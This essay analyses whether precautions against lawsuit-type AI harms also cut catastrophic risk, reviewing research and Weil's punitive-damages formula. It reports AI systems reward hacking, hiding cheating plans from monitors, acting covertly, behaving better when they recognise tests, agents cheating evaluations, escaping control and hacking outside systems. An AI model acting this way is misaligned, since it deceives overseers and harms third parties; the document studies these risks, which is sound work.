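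The simplest remedy was to patch the training tasks so that cheating no longer worked. Models trained on the patched tasks did not learn to cheat and showed no comparable rise in misalignment. Weil's proposal depends on this kind of link. Customers dislike software that doesn't work, and a developer that patches its tasks to satisfy them also removes a source of more serious misbehaviour. But the loopholes can be hard to find, and as models take on harder tasks, a developer may not notice that some of the solutions it rewards are fake.

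A stranger remedy, inoculation prompting, gives the model permission to cheat during training. The developer adds an instruction to the training task saying, for example, that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat but does not seem to connect cheating with being malicious. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the inoculated model's misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found this remedy the most reliable of those they tested, but Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their models.

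Inoculation prompting is an extreme case in terms of elasticity, because it can reduce sabotage by a large percentage while leaving the customer with the same faulty software, and so the same compensable harm. A developer concerned only with lawsuits over faulty software would have no reason to use it. But adding a sentence to a training prompt costs almost nothing, and Anthropic already includes the technique in the document it uses to shape Claude's character.

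Jose and Stastny also tried to implant the same idea before the training began, using about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when someone argued with it. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had never seen the documents. Learning to describe cheating favourably did not protect the model from misalignment and may have made the problem worse.

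The documents may have failed because they had to overcome the model's existing association between cheating and bad character. When the researchers used documents to create a new association, between reward hacking and a particular approach to ethics, later training spread it as intended. This fits the more positive result in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which used documents about a model's intended values and reported substantially less agentic misalignment after further training. When OpenAI trained models on documents about alignment, however, the benefits often disappeared after further training and did not extend to more realistic tests.

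Punishing visible misbehaviour can also teach a model to hide it. OpenAI's researchers (Baker and colleagues) found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it eventually learned to hide those plans and still often cheated. A developer could accidentally cause a similar problem by training a model against whatever its monitors detected. The number of incidents would fall, but the monitors would become less useful for detecting the dangerous cases.

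### Training models not to act covertly

In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, targeted a dangerous failure directly. They trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Before acting, the models had to reason about written principles that forbade them. Covert actions became much rarer, including in situations unlike those in training, but did not stop entirely.

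The models also mentioned more often that they might be taking a test, and this awareness made them behave better, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would last in normal use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) confirm in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of situations it believes are real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, researchers will measure a rate of 8.2%. If training then teaches it only to recognise four-fifths of the tests, the measured rate drops to 2.8%. The training appears to have removed about two-thirds of the covert actions, although the model behaves exactly as before outside the laboratory.

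The training by Apollo Research and OpenAI may still have helped, but it was a deliberate attempt to prevent scheming. Even a perfect result would not show that a developer can prevent scheming as a side effect of avoiding lawsuits. Lawsuits may encourage such training more as companies use agents for work where a hidden error costs money. An accounting agent that conceals a mistake does compensable harm, and the simplest way to prevent that may be to train it to report its mistakes.

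### Automated repairs for ten failures

Alignment training is less attractive to buy than a filter, partly because it takes skilled people a long time. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do the work. For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small model, testing them and reading each other's results.

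Some of the ten behaviors resemble conduct that companies are already sued over, such as making unsupported claims or agreeing with a user's false beliefs. Others, such as deception, reward hacking and seeking power, are closer to the failures people fear could cause a catastrophe.

The agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five public tests for each failure. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the model closed on each test, so a rise from 40 to 70 out of 100 counted as half. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. An agent that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero, while a simple average would give 40%. This kept agents from getting a high combined score while neglecting some of the tests.

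Each repair generalised well within the failure it targeted. All ten improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. But when the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. A developer that responds to a single complaint, and checks only whether that complaint would recur, is working in much the same way.

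These results show that a repair for deception can work on new examples of deception, but not that a repair for flattery also reduces deception, because the agents handled each failure separately in the main experiment. Chen and colleagues later had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the much larger Claude Opus 4.8. Because repairing one failure can worsen another, they made Sonnet address all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one significantly worse. The resulting model scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

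The low cost may matter more than the generalisation. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the computers that trained the models. If automation cut the cost of alignment training from $30 million to below $25 million, the hypothetical developer described earlier would buy it along with the filter. If a company could repair power-seeking for a few thousand dollars, it would matter less whether a repair for flattery also reduced power-seeking.

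Cheap repairs are available only for failures that someone can measure. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents can't work on a failure so rare or new that no test for it exists. They also did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

### When one repair makes another failure worse

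Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested a remedy on several failures in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way when someone rephrases a question or adds a misleading hint. Developers like such methods because the model supplies its own example answers, so nobody has to write them. The researchers first gave open models a particular fault and then applied the training.

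Two of the seven methods had especially large effects. The table gives the average change in how often the models misbehaved, in percentage points.

| Fault given to the model | Matching its answers | Matching its internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The same training therefore reduced two faults linked to serious misalignment but made models more likely to flatter users, which is close to what plaintiffs allege in the lawsuits over delusions. A developer worried mainly about those lawsuits would avoid this training, even though it might reduce catastrophic risk.

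Africa and Mani suggest that the effect of training a model on its own answers depends on how stable the fault is. A sycophantic model flatters people in much the same way however they phrase the question, so the training reinforces the habit. Reward hacking took many different forms, which made it easier to disrupt. They expect scheming to be stable, like sycophancy, but did not test this. If they are right, this kind of training could strengthen the most dangerous fault while removing more visible ones.

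A developer may be able to use consistency training safely if it corrects sycophancy first. Under Africa and Mani's other methods, sycophancy rose by about 20 percentage points in Llama base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, but hardly changed in versions that had been.

There is also some evidence that training can spread good behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models at OpenAI for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations. They report improvements on dozens of alignment tests, including in areas the training had not covered, and say the gains persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour. This is the most hopeful result for reducing larger risks through ordinary improvements, though the researchers were trying to improve behaviour broadly rather than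 respond to one kind of complaint.

### Safeguards against misuse

A model can do everything its developer intended for ordinary customers and still help a terrorist. Developers therefore use dedicated safeguards against biological and cyber misuse. They run classifiers, programs that scan requests and replies for signs of weapons work, and may restrict their most capable models to customers whose identity they have checked.

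A safeguard such as a classifier uses computing power on every conversation it reads, and it sometimes blocks a biologist's legitimate question. Anthropic reports both problems in its published work on classifiers, though it found later versions much cheaper to run than the first. Suppose the invented developer spends $1 billion a year on running its models and a classifier adds 2% to that. The classifier would cost $20 million a year, four times as much as the self-harm filter. It would save the developer almost nothing in damages, because nobody has yet sued over a biological attack planned with its model.

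A large biological attack would also kill too many people for the developer to compensate. Cyber misuse is different because criminals already use computers to steal modest sums from identifiable victims, and a developer could afford to cover those losses. But a victim would have to find out which model the thief used and persuade a court to hold its developer responsible for another person's crime. Until plaintiffs win such cases, developers will need other reasons to pay for cyber safeguards.

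Training models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, is probably the best prospect for reducing both everyday and catastrophic harms. OpenAI says Adam Raine's mention of a fictional character was a jailbreak. Someone who wants help with a weapon could also ask the model to play a part. The toxic persona feature activates strongly on jailbreaks of this kind, so misuse and misalignment may involve some of the same internal mechanisms. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents trained a model to resist three types of jailbreak, and its resistance improved on a test the agents had not seen. A developer that did this to prevent suicides might also make its model harder to misuse for terrorism.

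Other repairs could weaken these defences. After Africa and Mani applied consistency training, their models' average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs, including many in which the training had reduced the original fault.

Training a model to decline questions it can't answer may not help much against misuse either. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals of such questions (knowledge refusals) with refusals of dangerous requests (safety refusals), and finds that they involve partly the same internal activity. A detector trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy. These results are only a hint, because detecting a refusal is different from causing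 one, but they suggest that a developer that gets its model to decline more questions it can't answer, to avoid defamation suits, should not expect it to refuse more weapons requests as a result.

### What the tests leave open

The table compares the main remedies by whether their effects spread beyond the failure they address most directly.

| Remedy | Direct effect | Effect on other failures |
|---|---|---|
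| Patching training tasks | Stops the model from learning to cheat | Prevents the wider misalignment that can follow cheating |
| Retraining on secure code | Improves the code | Removed nearly all misaligned answers in one model |
| Inoculation prompting | Leaves cheating in place | Prevented wider misalignment in two studies but not in a third |
| Safety training on chats | Improves behaviour in chats | Left misalignment in agentic tasks |
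| Documents approving of reward hacking | Change what the model says about it | Failed to prevent misalignment and may have increased it |
| Consistency training | Reduces reward hacking | Reduces emergent misalignment but can increase sycophancy and harmful compliance |
| Automated repairs | Work on new tests of the same failure | Unknown when agents repair one failure at a time |
| Output filters and misuse classifiers | Block particular kinds of reply | None expected, because the model stays the same |

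Nearly all the successful examples change how a model learns, which supports the earlier expectation that such precautions have a higher elasticity than filters.

Even the best of these results concern behaviour in tests, and a model may pass a test for the wrong reason. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right. Nobody could have detected the mistake without moving the coin. Similarly, a model that has learned to please its examiners will look the same as an honest one in any test where honesty pleases them.

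Some failures appear only when a model works for longer than a test lasts. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that its staff had seen new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on these failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before letting some staff use the model again. It found the failures because they were visible and it could still stop the model.

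Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could then see 1,000 failures a day. Most would probably be harmless, but a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

None of these experiments measures uninsurable risk. If a remedy halves the number of trials in which a model frames an imaginary colleague, the chance of a real catastrophe may fall by half, by much less or not at all. The effect depends partly on whether the remaining misbehaviour comes from models that make careless mistakes or from models that wait for a better opportunity. In Weil's clinical trial, a more patient system might have treated the volunteers honestly and passed every test, so the company would have found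 nothing to correct.

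## How the link could be measured for AI systems

Nobody can count AI catastrophes, so a study of whether a precaution prevents them has to measure something else. Medical researchers have the same problem when an outcome is rare or takes years to appear. They often use a surrogate measure, something easier to observe, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Weil's plan in effect uses compensable harm as a surrogate for catastrophic risk.

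### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that drugs used to suppress premature heartbeats in heart attack survivors increased deaths. Suppressing these beats had seemed sensible because doctors in the 1980s knew that survivors who had many of them were more likely to die suddenly. The trial studied more than 1,700 patients between 1986 and 1989, and *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* reports that they received encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo.

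*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a smaller trial of a similar drug, lorcainide. In the sixth week, doctors found severe rhythm disturbances in 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients they could still monitor, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. By then, 9 of the 48 patients given lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 given placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic agent, which was true of its effect on heart rhythm.

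Premature heartbeats can predict death because a damaged heart causes both. A drug that removes the premature beats does not repair the heart, and it may also provoke more dangerous rhythms. An output filter is like a drug that only removes the beats, because it blocks harmful outputs without changing the model. Training that teaches a model to hide its misbehaviour is closer to lorcainide, because it may also add a new danger.

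Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, review the methods statisticians use to check a surrogate. The best-known test comes from a 1989 paper by Ross Prentice. A surrogate passes if, once we know how a patient is doing on it, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help us predict the chance of death. Compensable harm fails this test in the earlier invented example, where the filter and the alignment training each halved compensable harm but left very different amounts of uninsurable harm.

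Some surrogates do better. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* analysed a cancer trial in which disease progression or death within two or three years seemed to explain the treatment's whole effect on five-year survival.

Weir and Taylor also distinguish evidence that patients with a better surrogate live longer from evidence that treatments which improve the surrogate more also save more lives. Patients with fewer premature heartbeats tended to live longer, but drugs that suppressed the beats did not save lives. For AI, the first kind of evidence compares models and the second compares precautions. A developer deciding which precautions to buy needs the second kind, but nearly all the published data are of the first.

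### What comparisons between models show

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) measure anything besides general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining its results on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics and medicine, weighted so that the models' scores differed as much as possible. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on the safety benchmarks.

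| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks mostly tracked capability. More capable models also flattered users more and showed more knowledge of weapons. This fits the earlier worry about the medical chatbot, although the models are now old and the developer of a real product would add safeguards.

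Later work gives reason to doubt that safety is a single quantity. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and found that one underlying factor explained 47% of the variation and three factors explained 77%. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often rank models quite differently. One popular test of social bias agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

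Small samples can also produce links that aren't there. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' skill at recognising harmless behaviour with their reluctance to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. They also found that more capable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour across 21 models. This weakened to −0.16 across 40 models, though they could not tell from the data whether the relationship had really changed.

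Even a stable correlation would not give the elasticity. Two companies' models differ in size, training data and hundreds of other choices, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of one precaution.

### A study that compares precautions

A better study would start with one model and change one safety measure at a time. Some measures to test could come from Weil's AXRP interview, where he listed options for a developer that finds signs of misalignment before release. The cheapest is to train away the specific failure it noticed, using human ratings of the model's answers, but he thinks this would almost certainly leave the underlying problem in place. The developer could also return to an earlier version and retrain it, or spend more on training against deliberately difficult cases. The most expensive option is to wait for better tools. Researchers could also test the filters, warnings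 and network restrictions that companies have already adopted after lawsuits and intrusions.

The researchers would apply each precaution to a separate copy of the model and leave one copy unchanged. They would repeat any training several times, because the UK AI Security Institute got quite different rates of misbehaviour from two runs of the same training.

They would then record what each precaution costs, including staff time, computing power and lost business. Lost business is easy to overlook, but Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A scoring rule can hide these refusals of harmless requests. On one benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, a program that labelled everything "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 real models.

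To measure the kind of harm that leads to lawsuits, researchers could write long test conversations based on actual complaints, such as a teenager discussing suicide over several weeks or a patient asking about doses. They could test agents on realistic tasks in which a concealed mistake costs a customer money. Multiplying each failure rate by the number of users and a typical settlement would give an estimate of expected damages, though a very rough one, because many settlements are confidential.

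The same copies would also take tests related to catastrophe, which could measure how often a model sabotages its monitors, tries to leave its test environment or gives useful help with a weapon. People who design the precautions should not see these tests beforehand, because they may tune the precautions to the tests.

Finally, the researchers would rank the precautions by damages saved per dollar and calculate the elasticity of the cheapest ones. All the figures in the example table are invented. In it, the developer starts with $100 million of expected damages a year, sabotage and escape account for 60% of uninsurable risk, and help with weapons accounts for the other 40%.

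| Precaution (invented data) | Yearly cost | Cut in lawsuit-type harm | Damages saved per $1 | Cut in sabotage and escape | Cut in help with weapons | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm filter | $5m | 40% | $8.00 | 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Jailbreak training | $10m | 20% | $2.00 | 5% | 40% | 0.95 |
| Training against flattery | $20m | 30% | $1.50 | 15% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Larger, more accurate model | $25m | 30% | $1.20 | −10% | −30% | −0.6 |

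If sabotage and escape make up 60% of uninsurable risk, jailbreak training cuts that risk by 0.6 × 5% plus 0.4 × 40%, or 19%. Dividing this by the 20% cut in lawsuit-type harm gives a ratio of 0.95. Someone who attributes 90% of the risk to sabotage and escape would calculate 0.43 from the same results. The study can measure how much each precaution reduces each danger, but readers have to decide how much weight to give each danger.

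The developer in this table buys the filter first. The researchers should then install it on every copy and retest the other precautions, because the developer is now deciding what to add to the filter.

Much of this is feasible today. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sabotage from 10% of trials to 9%, researchers would need about 13,500 independent trials of each version, which automated tests could provide. They should publish both percentage cuts as well as their ratio, the elasticity. When a precaution barely changes lawsuit-type harm, as with containment for a chatbot, the ratio's denominator is close to zero, so a few test results can change the elasticity greatly.

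### Whether a system could, and whether it would

The weights in the table could be estimated with a method Weil suggests in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The method is to list the specific pathways by which a system could cause an uninsurable catastrophe and run two sets of evaluations on each. One set estimates the probability that the system is capable of following the pathway. The other estimates the probability that it would do so if it were capable.

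Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model could disable the controls on a power grid and, if it could, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it would. If doing so would cause $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 million. If another pathway, in which the model helps someone make a pathogen, adds $200 million, the total is $300 million.

Weil calls such a sum a lower bound because it leaves out pathways that nobody thought to test. This is right unless the estimates are too high, which could happen if evaluators count one scenario under two headings or overestimate the chance that a model would attack a grid.

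The missing pathways matter more for the elasticity. If a precaution halves the $300 million, it seems to cut uninsurable risk by 50%. But if untested pathways add another $700 million and the precaution does nothing about them, the real cut is 15%. The real cut could also exceed 50% if the precaution works better on the untested pathways than on the tested ones. We therefore can't bound the elasticity by knowing only a lower bound on the total risk.

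Separating whether a model could do harm from whether it would is still useful, because different precautions affect each. Alignment training should mainly reduce the chance that a model would do harm, while greater capability is likely to increase the chance that it could. Weil also lists broader warning signs, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown and colluding with other AI systems. These may provide some evidence of pathways that evaluators have missed, but they are hard to turn into probabilities.

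### Why a clean record proves so little

Catastrophic behaviour may be far too rare to appear in a test. If a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million trials without a failure.

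Public tests fall far short of this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model which produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The largest set it reviewed had 2,100 prompts, and a perfect score there would still not rule out a failure rate of one in 701.

Measuring an elasticity is harder than ruling out a failure, because researchers must see enough failures to tell whether they have become rarer. For the same 80% chance as before of detecting that a precaution cuts the failure rate from one in a million to one in two million, they would need nearly 50 million trials with the precaution and as many without it. Even at $1 a trial, testing that one precaution would cost almost $100 million.

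The trials also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared what developers report. An OpenAI result covered repeated attempts at a single task, while Google, in its Gemini report, allowed 5 to 30 attempts at each challenge depending on its difficulty. Thirty attempts at each of 100 tasks are not 3,000 independent trials. Trying each prompt only once isn't enough either. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) took 100 samples for each combination of model, prompt and randomness setting, and harmful replies appeared at every randomness setting.

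Testing each safeguard separately helps with the problem much more if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail together and each has passed 1,000 tests. Each failure rate is then probably below 0.3%. If the failures are independent, multiplying the three rates suggests a joint rate below one in 37 million. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a more cautious formula from 2020 that doesn't assume independence. It adds up the tests, so 3,000 clean results give a bound of one in 1,000.

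### Test awareness and shared blind spots

A model that misbehaves only when it detects no sign of testing could pass all three million trials. The 3/n rule is valid only if the trials resemble real use, and running more trials does not make them more realistic.

Researchers can at least check how much test awareness affects the elasticity. They could mix real tasks, with users' consent, among the artificial ones, then compare the trials in which the model showed signs of recognising a test with the rest. They should not count a reduction in sabotage that appears only in recognised tests. The comparison is imperfect, because a model may recognise a test without showing it.

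A different error arises if researchers use the same AI system to judge both kinds of harm. If that judge favours confident, polite replies, a precaution that makes the model more polite will seem to reduce both self-harm and sabotage. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to agree more than benchmarks on the same subject, and that scoring by an AI judge had an especially strong effect. A study of the elasticity should therefore judge the two harms by different methods. For example, people could read the conversations about self-harm, while a program checks whether an agent switched off its monitor.

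### Incidents, new releases and forecasts

Data on real incidents avoid the artificiality of tests, but they rarely include how many times the systems ran. California cites about 80 incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Without knowing how many times the agents ran, outsiders couldn't tell whether a drop to 40 meant safer agents or fewer tests. Companies also miss some incidents, and those may be the most worrying.

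Incident reports would be more useful if investigators recorded which safeguards were still working when the agents stopped, as the US nuclear regulator does for reactor malfunctions. They could then see whether the company's cheapest fix strengthened one of those safeguards or merely prevented a repeat of the same minor damage. But they couldn't calculate the chance of a catastrophe without knowing how often AI safeguards fail.

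Comparing a model with its successor can't isolate the effect of one safety measure, because much else changes at the same time. A developer can do better by introducing a new filter for a random half of its users while keeping the model the same. This would measure the filter's effect on ordinary injuries under real conditions, which laboratory conversations can only imitate, but it would provide almost no evidence about catastrophic risk.

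Experts could fill some of the gap by forecasting how much each precaution would reduce uninsurable risk. Some proposals for charging developers risk fees already rely on expert surveys. The forecasters should also predict the results of the laboratory study, so that researchers can give more weight to the forecasts of those who do well. But skill at predicting how often a model will sabotage a monitor next month may not carry over to predicting a disaster that has never happened.

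### Results that would change the answer

The best result for Weil's plan would be that the precautions with the lowest cost per dollar of damages saved also made sabotage, escape and help with weapons much less common. An elasticity above 0.5 would be encouraging if it held for several developers' models, persisted after further training and appeared in tests the models did not recognise as tests. Finding it only for expensive alignment training would not be enough, since a developer could still buy only the cheaper filter.

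A large fall in lawsuit-type harm with almost no change in the dangerous behaviours would be evidence of a low elasticity. A small study that fails to detect a change would not show this. For example, if a filter cuts lawsuit-type harm by 40% and its effect on the dangerous behaviours could be between a 10% rise and a 30% fall, the elasticity could be between −0.25 and 0.75.

A negative elasticity would show up as an increase in dangerous behaviour after the precaution is adopted. Researchers should look for this especially when a developer replaces a model with a more capable one or trains a model against its own monitors. Fewer alarms would not show that a model trained this way is safer, so researchers would need to give it opportunities for sabotage that they can check without the monitors. They should also count any growth in use that the precaution encourages, since it could cancel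 a small cut in the risk per user.

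## Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's proposed punitive damages for near misses would make a developer pay for catastrophic risk even if the measures it takes to avoid ordinary lawsuits do nothing to reduce that risk. The damages could give developers a financial reason to invest even in containment, which prevents almost none of the injuries that chatbot users sue over. But they work only if near misses reach court, and keeping them out of court may cost a developer less than making its systems safe.

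### How the formula divides the charge

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for S, the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct |
| CP | The plaintiff's compensatory damages |
| CT | Total expected compensable harm from the same conduct |
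| EP | Elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, meaning how far precautions against it also cut uninsurable risk |
| EA | Average elasticity for all the compensable harms |

N is the total charge. The first fraction divides it among the plaintiffs according to how badly the system hurt them, and the second increases the shares of those whose injuries are more closely linked to the catastrophic risk.

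Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial injures two volunteers. It lies to one about the drug's dangers, causing $1 million of harm, and miscalculates the other's dose, causing $3 million. The elasticity is 1 for precautions against lying and 0.2 for precautions against dosing errors. The expected uninsurable harm, N, is $80 million.

The first volunteer suffered a quarter of the harm and the second three-quarters, so the average elasticity, weighted by harm, is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. The first volunteer, who was lied to, receives $80 million × 0.25 × (1 ÷ 0.4) = $50 million. The second receives $80 million × 0.75 × (0.2 ÷ 0.4) = $30 million. The two awards total $80 million, which equals N.

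The awards always add up to N if EA is weighted by each plaintiff's harm. Multiplying each plaintiff's harm by the matching elasticity and adding the results gives CT × EA, which cancels the formula's denominator. Weil refers only to an "average" elasticity, but a simple average can give the wrong total. The simple average of 1 and 0.2 is 0.6, which would make the two awards total only $53 million, a third less than N.

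If the developer eliminates the dosing errors, it saves $3 million in compensatory damages but still owes $80 million in punitive damages, because the first volunteer now receives all of N. If it instead halves the uninsurable risk and prevents neither injury, it saves $40 million. The developer in the earlier hypothetical refused to spend $40 million a year on containment that saved at most $2 million in damages. If it also had to pay for its $1 billion a year of uninsurable harm, containment would save it $300 million. A court that could apply the formula accurately would therefore largely solve the problem of the cheap filter.

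The elasticities affect who receives the money but not the total. A developer whose compensable harms all had an elasticity of 0.02 would still owe all of N, because EA would also be 0.02. Weil prevents this with a separate condition that punitive damages apply only where efforts against the smaller harm would tend to reduce uninsurable risk. The condition keeps the question of human extinction out of defamation suits, but it also lets a developer avoid punitive damages by eliminating only the injuries that meet it.

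In his Lawfare essay, Weil works through a larger version of the clinical trial. The system harms 100 participants by $100,000 each, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, so N is $2 billion. Each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the harm.

N describes the risk at the time the developer trained or deployed the system, as a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated it. The injury is evidence that the system was misaligned, but it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw the system. Weil wants courts to ignore both effects when estimating the risk. They may still use the failure to decide which paths to catastrophe to examine, and Weil told AXRP that it can also reveal what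 the developer knew or should have known.

### How often near misses must happen

Weil defines CT as the compensable harm a developer could have expected, but he later describes estimating it by measuring the harm the system has actually done. His clinical-trial figures also use actual harm. If CT means actual harm, the developer owes N when a near miss leads to a successful lawsuit and nothing otherwise.

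If such cases occur randomly and independently, with an average of λ per system, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), where e is about 2.718. The table applies this formula to a system with an N of $2 billion. The last column gives the total award that would raise the developer's expected payment back to $2 billion.

| Expected cases (λ) | Chance of at least one | Expected payment if awards total $2bn | Award needed |
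|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | $1.9bn | $2.1bn |
| 1 | 63% | $1.3bn | $3.2bn |
| 0.1 | 10% | $190m | $21bn |
| 0.01 | 1% | $20m | $201bn |

The larger awards follow a principle economists already apply to punitive damages. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that courts should ordinarily award these damages if and only if an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If injurers pay for only one accident in four, a court can restore the deterrent by making them pay four times the harm for that one.

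Weil's formula already includes the same correction if CT is the harm the developer could have expected. Suppose the clinical-trial system had a 10% chance of injuring its participants. The expected harm would then be $1 million instead of $10 million, so each participant's share of N, and each award, would be ten times as large.

However, larger awards are harder to collect. The developer in an earlier example could pay at most $50 billion. With 0.01 expected cases, it would have a 1% chance of losing that sum, so its expected payment would be about $500 million, a quarter of N. Modest safety improvements would save it nothing, because even halving the risk would only reduce the award from $201 billion to about $100 billion, twice what it could pay. Punitive damages were supposed to overcome the judgment-proof problem, but the same problem limits them if near misses are rare enough.

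Weil writes in his essay for Noema that the largest harm punitive damages can cover depends on the ratio of warning shots to uninsurable catastrophes. With 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, they can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten, only up to ten times that loss.

Punitive damages can fully cover the risk of extinction only if there are very many near misses for each extinction. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be an $80 quadrillion loss, not counting future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore has an expected cost of $80 billion, eight times the largest insurance policies Weil knows of. Covering that cost would take 80,000 near misses for each extinction if developers could pay $1 trillion, or eight million if they could pay $10 billion.

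Lower ratios would still be useful against smaller disasters. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe and a limit of $10 billion, the charge could cover a loss of $10 trillion, equivalent to about a million deaths.

### What the 2026 intrusions suggest

When Weil published his proposal in 2024, nobody knew whether AI systems would produce the kind of near misses it depends on. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations, and California cites more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. Near misses in which systems escape their developer's control therefore don't seem to be rare.

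But counting near misses doesn't show how many occur for each catastrophe. If each of 80 comparable, independent incidents had a 3.7% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. The data are therefore compatible with one catastrophe per 27 incidents or one per million. If the rate were one in 27, a developer able to pay $10 billion could be charged in full only for catastrophes costing up to $270 billion.

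Very few of these incidents led to lawsuits from the people or companies the agents harmed. Hugging Face chose not to sue, and many of OpenAI's incidents may have harmed nobody outside the company. If each of 80 incidents independently had a 1% chance of producing a successful claim, the expected number of successful claims would be 0.8, and the developer would still have a 45% chance of paying no damages.

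The harm can also be tiny. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. If the lost place was worth $30, nobody would normally sue over it. If the customer did sue and was the AI system's only victim, the court would award them the whole of N under Weil's formula, which could be billions of dollars. The court would also have to decide how much of this the user, the agent's seller and the developer of the underlying model should each pay.

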